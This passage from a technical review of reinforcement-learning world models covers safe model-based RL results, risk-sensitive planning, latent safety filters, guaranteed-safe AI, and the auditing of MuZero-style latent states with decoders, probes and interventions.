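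They tested it on seven simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, push objects or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The table gives the reward and cost per episode after 5 million steps. TD-MPC2 ignores costs, while SafeDreamer adds a cost limit to Dreamer and learns by reconstructing observations.

| Task | SPOWL: reward, cost | TD-MPC2: reward, cost | SafeDreamer: reward, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
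| Point robot, goal | 26.9, 1.5 | 27.5, 52.3 | 12.0, 10.3 |
| Point robot, harder goal | 13.7, 4.8 | 27.4, 179.0 | 5.2, 0 |
| Point robot, pushing | 18.7, 1.8 | 20.8, 34.2 | 12.5, 7.3 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0, 5.4 | 33.4, 103.3 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Car, goal | 31.3, 1.0 | 34.8, 51.2 | 6.6, 0 |
| Dog, goal | 19.0, 0.3 | 27.9, 72.6 | 1.1, 0 |
| Ant, goal | 38.9, 2.0 | 61.0, 70.9 | 0.2, 0 |

SPOWL avoided most of the constraint violations, but lost a moderate amount of reward in four tasks and more in the rest. SafeDreamer's result for the ant is weak evidence, because SafeDreamer needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the ant's can end sooner. Adding a decoder to SPOWL made it no safer and clearly lowered its reward. So an agent can satisfy a constraint even if its model reconstructs nothing, at least when the constraint has its own training signal and the sensors detect the hazard, as the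 robots' simulated lidar did here.

The cost limit is hard to set. If the planner limits only the cost within its three-step horizon, even a limit of 1 could allow about 70 violations in an episode of 200 steps. Including an estimate of long-run cost solves this, but early in training the estimates are so high that a fixed limit stops the agent from exploring. SPOWL therefore uses a moving threshold, though its agent still violates constraints early in training. *Towards Safe World Models* adds that methods which trade reward against cost may meet their budget only on average if the cost estimates are inaccurate.

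Other recent systems attach cost predictions to models that do generate or reconstruct what the agent sees. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) adds cost and safety predictors to DreamerV3 for driving. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the latent states of a video model to predict the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the next eight steps, but its predictor still learned from labelled collisions.

For planners that search a tree, as MuZero does, it also matters when the planner considers cost. *Threshold UCT* (2024) criticises an earlier method that builds the tree without regard to cost and applies the constraint only when choosing the final action. Such a tree may contain few safe alternatives. Threshold UCT weighs reward against the cost limit during the search as well. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) trains a cost predictor in advance and uses it to cut unsafe branches from the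 tree. Adding a cost check to a finished MuZero tree would have the flaw that Threshold UCT avoids, because the policy prior would already have chosen which branches to explore.

### When the average hides the risk

Suppose the cost is the number of litres of coolant spilled. On one route the robot always drips 0.01 litres. On another it spills nothing in 99 trips out of 100 and a full litre in the remaining one. The expected cost is 0.01 in both cases, so a limit on expected cost can't separate them, and a model with correct cost values may predict one where the other is true. (The ending worth 5 that replaced a gamble between 0 and 10 was the same kind of error.)

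One solution is to assign a cost of 1 to any spill of more than half a litre. The expected cost is then 0 for the first route and 0.01 for the second, which is the probability of a large spill. But someone has to choose the half-litre threshold before training. Another solution is to use a *risk measure*, which evaluates the whole distribution of outcomes instead of its average. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5 percent of trips. In those trips, the first route spills 0.01 litres on average and the second spills 0.2.

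Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that proper value equivalence is not enough for planning with risk measures. Their counterexample has one state and two actions. Action $a$ gives a reward of 0, and action $b$ gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. Every policy has value 0, so a model in which both actions always give a reward of 0 is proper value equivalent for all policies.

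With a discount of 0.5, the total return from always choosing $b$ is spread evenly between −2 and 2. Its worst 10 percent averages −1.8, and its variance is 4/3. An agent that dislikes variance should always choose $a$, but the two actions are identical in the model. Kastner and colleagues show more generally that every proper value-equivalent model is good enough for planning with a given risk measure only if that measure is an increasing function of the expected return. They also construct environments in which planning with the wrong model loses a sizeable share of the largest possible return, whatever the starting state.

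They propose two replacements. In the first, a model is *proper distribution equivalent* if, for every policy in the chosen set, it gives the same distribution of returns as the environment, not just the same mean. If the set contains all policies, then for any risk measure, a plan that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. However, a distribution can require infinitely many numbers to describe, so in general no program can match one exactly.

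The practical version, *statistical functional equivalence*, requires agreement only on a chosen list of statistics of the return, such as its mean and variance. Value equivalence is the special case in which the list contains only the mean. A model that agrees on the listed statistics is sufficient for planning with any risk measure that is a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. For example, if the list contains the mean and variance, an agent can plan to maximise the mean minus some multiple of the variance.

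Kastner and colleagues tested this in three small environments, training each model on 1,000 random policies, repeating the training 20 times, and then planning for the average of the worst half of outcomes (a CVaR level of 0.5). In all three, models that matched the first two moments of the return (the averages of the return and of its square) led to better results than proper value-equivalent models. In a simulation of option trading with 10,000 interactions, adding a moment-matching model to an existing risk-sensitive algorithm improved its results for CVaR levels below about 0.8. Adding a value-equivalent model didn't work well at low levels, where only the worst outcomes count. The moment-matching model's lead over a maximum-likelihood model grew when the researchers added irrelevant variables.

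CVaR isn't a weighted sum of the first two moments, so the theorem doesn't cover the tests in the small environments. Those tests suggest that knowing something about the spread helps even without the guarantee. Both new notions concern the distribution of *returns*, so if the leak affects neither reward nor cost, a distribution-equivalent model can omit it, just as a value-equivalent one can. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a tree search that combines the two approaches, with a limit on CVaR as part of the planning problem.

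### Watching the real robot

A coolant sensor under the robot doesn't depend on the world model. It can stop the robot a second after the hose cracks and keep the trail short. If someone then closes the north corridor, that prevents later leaks too. But the sensor can't stop the robot before the first leak, because there is nothing to detect until the hose cracks at the sill. It therefore acts too late when the harm is irreversible.

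Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, call this a *prediction gap*. They had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, under the constraint that no rice spill. Their world model, like DINO-WM, predicted features from a pretrained image encoder instead of reconstructing images. A simple classifier using the camera view was 99 percent accurate at recognising spills that had already happened. But in 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also received data from a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

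They then made the camera-only system more cautious through *conformal calibration*, which uses past failures to set a threshold that lets through only a chosen share of new ones, in this case 12 percent. Both systems allowed 14 percent of the pours from a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the system with touch allowed 60 percent and the camera-only system 18 percent. Calibration made the camera-only system roughly as safe as the one with touch, but also made it refuse most of the harmless pours.

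### Latent safety filters

A *latent safety filter* tries to act earlier, by checking each proposed action in the world model's latent space and switching to a fallback when the action looks unsafe. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced a version in which a classifier $\ell(z)$ assigns a negative number to latent states that count as failures. The filter learns

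$$Q(z,a)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a'}Q(z',a')\big\}$$

where $z'$ is the next latent state that the model predicts. $Q$ is the lowest safety margin along the safest future that is still available after action $a$. Unlike an expected cost, it doesn't average a brief disaster over many quiet steps. But if a leaking and an intact robot share a latent state, $\ell$ gives them the same margin.

Kim and colleagues tried such a filter on a pan of wax that the arm had to lift off a hotplate before it passed 72°C. The world model was a Dreamer, which reconstructs images. The filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials when it had only an ordinary camera, and every time when it also had an infrared camera. Reconstructing the ordinary camera's images didn't help because even an accurate picture of the wax shows little about its temperature.

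A third version received only the ordinary image but was trained to also reconstruct the infrared image. It too lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though it tended to act earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. Its encoder carried no more information about safety than the camera-only model's. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with the model learning from the infrared images that lifting cools the pan, even though it couldn't tell how hot the pan was. For the delivery robot, this suggests fitting coolant sensors to a few test robots and training the whole fleet's model on their data.

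A latent state can also omit a variable that is visible in the model's input. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) put a block at a random place in a maze through which a planner steers a ball. The camera images showed the block, and the world model learned to predict its next latent state without reconstructing those images. To test whether the latent state represented the block, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The safety filter on the planner's latent state gave the same output for both scenes in every pair.

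Mootz and colleagues quantify the conflict between sound and useful checks. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazardous one, a filter that gives one verdict per cell must refuse all ten to avoid the hazard. The *overlap* is the share of all safe actions that lie in cells with at least one hazardous action. They prove that this is also the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while refusing every hazardous action in the data.

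They compared three designs. In the first, a classifier reads the unchanged planner's latent state. In the second, the world model also trains on safety labels, as it would with an added cost prediction. In the third, a separate safety encoder trains only on the labels. The filters in the last three columns use trained classifiers instead of cells, and their thresholds let through about 2 percent of all hazards.

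| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Collisions with the block accepted | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner's | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Trained jointly on labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of the goals, but nearly half of all episodes ended in a collision. The 15 percent in the first row shows a weakness of calibration. The filter met its target for hazards overall, most of which involved walls, but let through far more of the hazards that its latent state couldn't represent.

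The joint-training result is the most worrying for the idea of adding a cost prediction, because the labels barely changed what the latent state retained. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one maze and a single training run for each of the first two designs. An added loss worked much better in the cart-pole study, where Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian trained 30 encoders with a term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state, and 30 without it. With the term, the average error in the recovered position fell from 14 centimetres to 0.6. If the estimates behind their safety bound are right, some region of the track was provably usable for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the term, and for none of the 29 encoders trained without it that kept the cart on the track. However, these encoders received the true physical state as input, which is much easier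 to work with than a camera image.

The same study found that accurate latent dynamics do not indicate a safe encoder. The model error was slightly larger on average for the encoders with the extra term than for those without it. The two groups were separated by how much the true safety margin varied among states with nearly the same latent state.

*AnySafe* (2025) relaxes the requirement to name the constraint before training. Its filter is trained with any image from the data as a possible constraint, so at run time a user can give it an image of the situation to avoid, such as a puddle. This works only for constraints that an image can show and the encoder retains, which excludes a cracked hose inside the robot's casing. Filters also inherit the world model's errors. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), they can fail when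 the model predicts outcomes in situations its training data covered poorly.

### What guaranteed-safe AI asks of a world model

Some researchers want much stronger assurance than a calibrated filter gives. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

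The world model has to describe states in enough detail to express the specification, and it has to cover every future effect that the specification concerns. For the delivery robot, the specification might be "the hose never cracks". A model that keeps only the robot's position does not represent the hose, so a verifier cannot use it to check this specification. The verifier could correctly prove that the robot reaches the loading bay, but that would not show whether the hose cracks.

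Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model of the world, so a model may leave out the lamp if no specification mentions it. In a value-equivalent model such as MuZero's, the reward determines which variables to keep, while in guaranteed-safe AI the specification does. A specification can also express things that a reward usually can't, such as rules about the order of events or about what would have happened otherwise.

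"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks approaches to world modelling from Level 0, which uses no world model, to Level 5, which needs none because the specification holds in all possible worlds. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law. MuZero's model would reach Level 1 at best, since it predicts only rewards, values and policies.

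Later work keeps the requirement but differs on how to meet it. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the model has to be symbolic or conventional software, because nobody can prove useful properties of a neural network's world model. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, wants agents to learn models that a verifier can analyse during training, together with an estimate of how far each model departs from reality. In one of his examples, a package-delivery agent trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts use the shortcut and the agent has hardly any data on them. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of model error are too conservative and usually assume that the agent's data don't change, which is false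 for an agent that keeps learning.

### Objections to the requirement

The most obvious objection is that the world is too complex for such a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists this approach among its research directions, says that such models "remain challenging to construct". Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most 0.001 at each step, a property proved for 100 steps holds with probability at least $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 percent. This helps only if someone can justify the 0.001, and a low MuZero loss does not provide such a figure for the hose.

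They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. Value equivalence weakens this argument. MuZero plans at a superhuman level in Go with a model that only has to represent what affects its values. A dangerous agent could likewise plan well without accurately modeling the harms a specification names, so its success would show that good plans are possible but not that sufficiently accurate world models are.

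A different objection is that the specification can be wrong or incomplete even when the model is excellent. A constraint on the coolant, for example, is checked only if someone thinks to include it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that writing correct specifications is error-prone, and finds that small, stable requirements such as speed limits and workspace boundaries are easier to state than "cause no harm". Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is a fair reply to anyone who relies on a reward function, but it doesn't make the list of harms more complete.

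The requirement may also be stricter than necessary. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues prove that a model can merge states that differ in safety and still support a guarantee, provided the difference is bounded and the filter allows for it. In one of their examples, the latent state indicates a safety margin of 0.5, and the states it merges can be at most 0.4 worse, so the true margin is at least 0.1. This works for quantities such as distance or temperature, where a robot can keep some margin, but not for the hose, which is either cracked or not.

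The planner and the verifier can use separate models, so the planner doesn't need a model detailed enough for verification, which might be too slow or too inaccurate for planning. That was the reason to prefer value equivalence. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the AI system works, so a MuZero-style planner could propose a route and a second model that includes the hose could check it. The maze experiment is a small precedent, since its best filter used its own encoder and left the planner unchanged. With this setup, the developers would have to build and maintain the second model, and its errors about door sills and hoses would matter as much as the planner's errors about reward do now.

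## Reading and auditing the hidden states

An auditor can read the actions, visit counts, rewards and values at every node of a MuZero search tree, but not what the node's latent state represents. For the delivery robot, an auditor would want to know what real situation a node three moves ahead represents, such as whether the robot has crossed the door sill and whether its hose is leaking. The auditor would also want to know whether the plan depends on these details, for example whether the robot would choose a different route if the model represented the hose differently.

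A simulator can replay the actions and show where the robot would really end up, but it can't show what the model represents at that point.

### Decoders and probes

A *decoder* is a network $D$ that turns a latent state into a predicted observation, $\hat o=D(z)$, such as a board or a video frame. A *probe* is a much smaller model that predicts one chosen fact. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat y=w\cdot z+b$$

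Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on latent states whose right answer $y$ they know, then test the probe on other states. For numerical facts they usually report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

Researchers can train probes and decoders together with the world model or afterwards. *H-JEPA* (2026), a method for planning from images, trains them afterwards. It freezes the finished world model, encodes a separate set of frames, and fits the probes and decoders to the resulting latent states. Training them therefore can't influence the model.

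A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, fitted linear probes to IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that predict video game frames. In Breakout, the probes recovered the paddle's position and the game score almost perfectly from both models, with $R^2$ above 0.99. But a linear probe on the raw pixels did about as well, so these results are weak evidence of what the models learned. The result for the ball's horizontal position is better evidence, because probes on the models reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 and 0.81, while a probe on the raw pixels had an $R^2$ of −1.31.

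### MuZero with a decoder in five games

The most detailed attempt to read MuZero's own latent states comes from Guei and colleagues, who trained it with a decoder on 9 by 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 by 15 board) and three Atari games. Their decoder roughly reverses the layers of the representation function. During training, they unrolled the model for $K=5$ steps and compared the decoded observation at each step with the real one:

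$$L=L_{\text{MuZero}}+\lambda_d\sum_{k=0}^{K}\ell\big(o_{t+k},D(z^k)\big)+\lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The decoder weight $\lambda_d$ is 1 for the board games and 25 for Atari, where the images are harder to reproduce. Only the Atari models use the consistency loss. The Atari decoder reproduces the current frame but not the seven earlier ones the model also receives, so its output doesn't directly show how fast anything is moving.

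The baseline for each game is a MuZero trained without a decoder. In the table, the board game figures are Elo ratings from 200 games against this baseline, whose rating is set at 1,000. The Atari figures are average scores over 100 games.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder | Decoded current observation | Effect of thousands of simulations per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 | Accurate | Stronger play |
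| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | Mostly accurate, some blurry extra stones | Stronger play |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Ball missing | Weaker play |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Moving figures unclear | Weaker play |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Ball blurry | No change |

The decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength. The Go result corresponds to winning about 62 percent of games against the baseline, but the decoder may have contributed little to that advantage. When Guei and colleagues trained Go models with eight combinations of loss weights, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend.

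They then decoded latent states after 1, 5, 10 and 20 unrolled steps. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for the first few steps but were blurry by step 20. In Atari, errors grew faster, especially for small and moving objects. The paddle and bricks in Breakout, the ghosts in Ms. Pacman, the ball in Pong and the on-screen scores tended to blur.

Guei and colleagues also compressed the observations into a few numbers and plotted whole games. In the board games, the decoded path followed the real one even when they unrolled the model for the whole game. In Atari, it did so only when they unrolled five steps, as in training. Such a plot captures the largest differences between observations, so it can look right even if a small object is missing.

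The final models were also harder to read on positions from early in training, which they no longer encountered in play. The decoded boards showed blurry stones that weren't on the real board, and the decoded Atari frames lacked bricks, ghosts or the ball. An auditor would have the same difficulty with any unusual situation, where audits often matter most.

### The missing ball in Breakout

The ball was missing from the decoded Breakout frames even with no unrolling. The model almost certainly still tracks the ball, because the agent scored about 359 points, which is hardly possible without reacting to it, and the agent's policy and value predictions come only from the latent state. The ball covers only a few pixels, so a decoder can leave it out with almost no effect on the average error.

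The latent state might therefore contain the ball's position in a form that the decoder didn't learn to use. Or it might contain only what the agent needs, such as where the paddle should be in half a second. Guei and colleagues' pictures don't show which is the case. A probe for the ball's position could help, but it might fail only because it is too simple.

### Impossible positions in a Gomoku tree

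Guei and colleagues decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree from a position where Black was about to win. The decoded boards were accurate for legal positions but blurry for nodes that stood for moves onto an occupied point or moves after the end of the game. In one of the blurry boards, White completed five in a row after Black had already won.

White's late five in a row didn't change the predicted winner, so MuZero's training on finished games seems to carry over to the search. To test this, Guei and colleagues took 500 recent games, unrolled the model to the end of each, and continued for another 100 steps. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end, twice as far as the model was unrolled in training.

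Search nodes past the end of the game were more common late in a game and in larger searches, which run out of legal moves to explore. An auditor can't treat an accurate value as evidence that a node represents a possible position. Blur in the decoder's output is a better clue but still unreliable, because the decoder blurs some legal positions too.

### Do the errors average out?

Guei and colleagues use the averaging in tree search to explain how MuZero can play so well even if its latent states become inaccurate after a few steps. The search compares actions by their average value over many nodes, so overestimates at some nodes can cancel underestimates at others.

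Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of action $i$, and let $\delta_{i,t}$ be the model's error in simulation $t$. After $n_i$ simulations, the search's estimate is

$$\bar X_i=\mu_i+\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

Based on their experiments, Guei and colleagues assume that individual errors tend to grow as the model unrolls further, but that the average error tends to shrink as the search adds more predictions. If the average error goes to zero, a classic theorem about tree search implies that the probability of choosing a wrong action also goes to zero as the number of simulations grows.

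To check the second assumption, Guei and colleagues compared values from unrolled latent states with values the same network computed from the real observations. They averaged both over 1, 15 or 30 consecutive steps. In Go, averaging made the difference much smaller. In Gomoku, it also reduced the difference, which levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference, which they attribute to the model consistently overestimating or underestimating the values.

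So the assumption fails in one of the three games and is uncertain in another. The reason is easier to see if we split each error into a constant bias $b$ and a random part with variance $\sigma^2$. If ρ is the correlation between the random parts of any two errors, the average of $n$ errors has an expected square of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

Suppose there is no bias, σ is 0.3 and the search averages 100 values. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 0.03. If their correlation is 0.2, it is about 0.14, and running more simulations cannot bring it below 0.13. Some correlation is likely in a search tree, because neighbouring nodes come from the same earlier latent state and the same networks produce all of them.

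A bias does no harm if it is the same for every action, because the actions keep their ranking. That may be why Pong's steady error didn't matter, though the game is also easy enough for the agent to score nearly perfectly with any amount of search. But MuZero's errors are larger for actions it rarely takes, so they are unlikely to be equal across actions. The search also visits high-value nodes more often, which favours overestimates. Guei and colleagues' test can't detect either effect, because it follows the moves of played games instead of the branches of a search tree.

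Larger searches also had mixed results. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku, but thousands made it worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors eventually harm the search, which would not happen if the errors averaged out.

Their main conclusion still seems right for searches of ordinary size, since all five agents played well with inaccurate latent states. However, averaging corrects only the values, not the states at individual nodes, so a good plan can come from a tree that an auditor mostly can't read.

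### Latent states that no observation produced

Only the root of the search tree comes from an observation, so a probe that works at the root may fail everywhere else. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) suggests this for MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The study used latent states of only four numbers and plotted them in three dimensions.

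Encouragingly, the encoded states largely preserved the two-dimensional space of the car's real position and velocity, although they stretched some parts and compressed others. MuZero had learned this structure from rewards alone. But in MountainCar, position and velocity both determine how soon the car can reach the top, so neither is an ignored variable like the lamp.

De Vries and colleagues followed the same real sequence of actions in two ways: by encoding each new observation, and by encoding only the first and unrolling the model from there. In repeated experiments, the two paths separated, and the unrolled latent states seemed to lie in a completely different region. MuZero can work with both regions because it trains its value and policy predictions on unrolled states, but a probe fitted only to encoded states has not been trained on the second region.

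A better approach is to fit the probe to unrolled states and label each one with the real state that followed. Recorded games provide these labels only for actions the agent took. The auditor needs a simulator to label the other branches of the tree. Nodes for illegal moves can't be labeled because they have no corresponding real state.

Probes can also fail when the surroundings change. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained probes in one room to decode an agent's direction and position, then applied them unchanged to TD-MPC's latent states in other rooms. How much they could decode depended on the room and the form of the observations.

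A probe can recover the current state perfectly even when the model predicts later states badly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this on a task where a cart has to swing up a pole. They gave a planner the true state and the true simulator, then added increasing amounts of noise to the simulator's predictions. The planner's reward fell, while a probe on the current state still had an $R^2$ of 1.

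### Information that no decoder can recover

Like latent safety filters, decoders and probes can't distinguish real situations that share a latent state, no matter how large the decoder or probe is. If the delivery robot's encoder maps leaking and intact hoses to the same $z$, the decoded image $D(z)$ is the same for both.

The picture will usually show something plausible. When a decoder trains on squared errors, its best output for each pixel is the average over all the real situations that share the latent state:

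$$D(z)=\mathbb E[o\mid z]$$

Suppose the hidden state doesn't encode whether the corridor lamp is on, and the lamp was on in 90 percent of the training images. The decoder then draws it at 90 percent brightness in every frame, even when it is off. Similarly, if the hidden state omits leaks and 2 percent of the recorded trips had one, the decoded floor always looks almost dry. An auditor could easily take this as evidence that the hose is intact.

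A decoder that produces sharp images would be even more misleading, because it would show just one of the possibilities clearly. To check whether the lamp in the picture comes from the latent state, an auditor can compare the decoded images for pairs of real situations that differ only in the lamp. If the images don't change, the decoder is filling in what is typical.

### When the decoder changes the model

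Training a decoder together with MuZero avoids some of these problems because the reconstruction loss trains the latent state to retain more of the observation. But the auditor is then examining a different model from the one trained without a decoder. Hamrick and colleagues found that adding a reconstruction loss barely changed MuZero's final performance, but concluded that it made the model more accurate. An agent trained without the loss may therefore play equally well with less accurate latent states, and pictures decoded from the jointly trained model would not show what those states contain.

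Guei and colleagues' Breakout models show how much the readability of hidden states can depend on training. The decoded frames were mostly wrong at decoder weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. Adding the consistency loss also made the frames markedly clearer. All these models scored similarly, between 331 and 384 points.

Fitting the decoder after training leaves the model unchanged, but if the ball is missing from the decoder's output, the decoder may just be too weak to find it. When developers control the training, the simplest solution is to train the agent with a decoder and deploy that same agent. Guei and colleagues' results suggest that training with a decoder reduces playing strength only slightly, at least for small networks trained with fewer than 20 simulations per move.

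### Readable variables that the plan ignores

Suppose a latent state consists of two numbers, a robot's position and 0.01 times the amount of leaked coolant. A probe can multiply the second number by 100 and recover the amount exactly. But the value network may give that number no weight, and then the leak has no effect on the plan.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for planners that score plans by how close they come to a goal image in latent space. Wang and colleagues trained four versions of a world model for pushing a T-shaped block. Probes could read the state and the actions about equally well from all four, with $R^2$ differing by at most 0.03, but the planner's success rate ranged from 49 to 93 percent. The versions differed in how well distances between latent states matched real progress towards the goal,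 which the probes didn't measure.

To find out whether a plan depends on a variable, one has to change the variable inside the model and see what happens. The simplest intervention moves the latent state along the direction that a probe found:

$$z'=z+\alpha w$$

For the delivery robot, an auditor could shift the root's latent state until the probe reads "leaking", run the search again and compare the visit counts. Another method is *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the same part computed from a different input. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used it on Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program trained in the style of AlphaZero. If patching in activations from a slightly altered position changes the output, the replaced part must have held information that the output depended on.

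### Changing an agent's plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues audited an agent by reading its plan and then changing it. The agent plays Sokoban, where it has to push boxes onto targets. It has no separate world model or search tree, but its internal state has a block of 32 numbers for each square of the board.

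Linear probes on the agent's hidden states predicted, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and the agent improved these paths when it had extra time before moving.

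To test whether the agent used these paths, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. With these vectors added in the last of its three layers, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8 percent of the time. With random vectors of similar size, it did so 27.8 percent of the time. In a version where the agent had to push a box along the longer route, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

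This is strong evidence, because the intervention produced a specific change the researchers had chosen beforehand. Zhang's intervention on IRIS was a less demanding test. Larger shifts of the model's internal state along a probe's direction changed its predictions more, but the test measured only the size of the change, not whether the ball moved to the intended place. A large enough shift in a random direction might have the same effect. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore compares each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

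### When probes and interventions disagree

In Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, probes on Leela could read the opponent's upcoming moves, but activation patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network used them. Cruz points out that the network may still have used them, since patching can miss effects spread over several parts of the network.

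Knowing that a network uses a variable isn't always enough to predict its choice either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined Leela's policy network without its usual tree search. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked another move first. Probes could read later moves of the winning line, and patching showed that this information affected the output. The network still chose wrongly, usually replacing a sacrifice or other forcing move with a quieter one.

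Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. When they steered the network against this preference, it played the winning move in 71.7 percent of the puzzles. In every puzzle, an auditor who stopped after finding the winning line inside the network would have wrongly expected the unsteered network to play it.

World models add another difficulty, because an edit has to persist as the model predicts further steps. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three world models (DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM) in three environments. They had each model predict several steps without new observations, replaced an internal activation at one step with the one that the real observation would have produced, and then let the model continue on its own for eight steps.

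The later predictions improved in all nine combinations of model and environment, by an average of 0.9 to 10.8 percentage points, but the benefit often faded. In CoinRun, a platform game, the correction raised STORM's accuracy about the terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 percent. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0 percent with the correction and 61.3 percent without it.

These corrections used the real observation, which isn't available for a hypothetical future. Yao and colleagues also tested ten kinds of edit that don't need it, and most had small and inconsistent effects. Edits calculated by inverting a probe changed later accuracy by −0.1 to +2.1 points. So if an auditor edits the hose variable and the robot's plan stays the same, there are at least three possible reasons. The plan may not depend on the hose, the edit may have been poor, or the dynamics may have overwritten the edit after a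 few steps.

Probes and the edits based on them also require someone to choose the variable in advance. *Sparse autoencoders* partly avoid this by rewriting an internal state as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies them to a driving planner and uses the features to steer it. People still have to work out what each feature means, and no feature can reveal information that the network has discarded.

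### Are models that reconstruct observations easier to audit?

Models such as Dreamer come with a decoder, so an auditor doesn't have to add one and can be sure of reading the model the agent uses. A decoded frame can also reveal mistakes nobody thought to look for, such as a wall in the wrong place, while a probe only predicts the property it was trained to predict. The decoder is a clear advantage over plain MuZero for checking anything large and visible.

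It is less clear that the latent states themselves are easier to read. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared DreamerV3 with two models that don't reconstruct observations, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. LeWM learns only to predict its own next latent state, without using rewards. The table gives their results for models trained on images of the cart and pole. Agreement is the $R^2$ between predicted and encoded latent states, as a percentage. Velocity error is a probe's error in predicting velocity, as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

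| Model | Agreement after 10 steps | Velocity error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | 63.8 | 9.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| LeWM | 96.7 | 10.2 |

DreamerV3's predictions stayed closer to its encoded states than TD-MPC2's did, but velocities were only slightly easier to read from its hidden states. LeWM's predictions matched its encoded states best by far, without reconstructing anything. But its planner earned a reward of only 151 from images, compared with 757 when the model received the true physical state. Across three simple control tasks, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that no model combined task success with accurate latent dynamics.

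Velocity is hard for all of these models because a single image doesn't show it. A frame decoded from a latent state can look perfect even if the state encodes the wrong speed for the falling pole. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received one frame at a time instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130 percent, which is higher than the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

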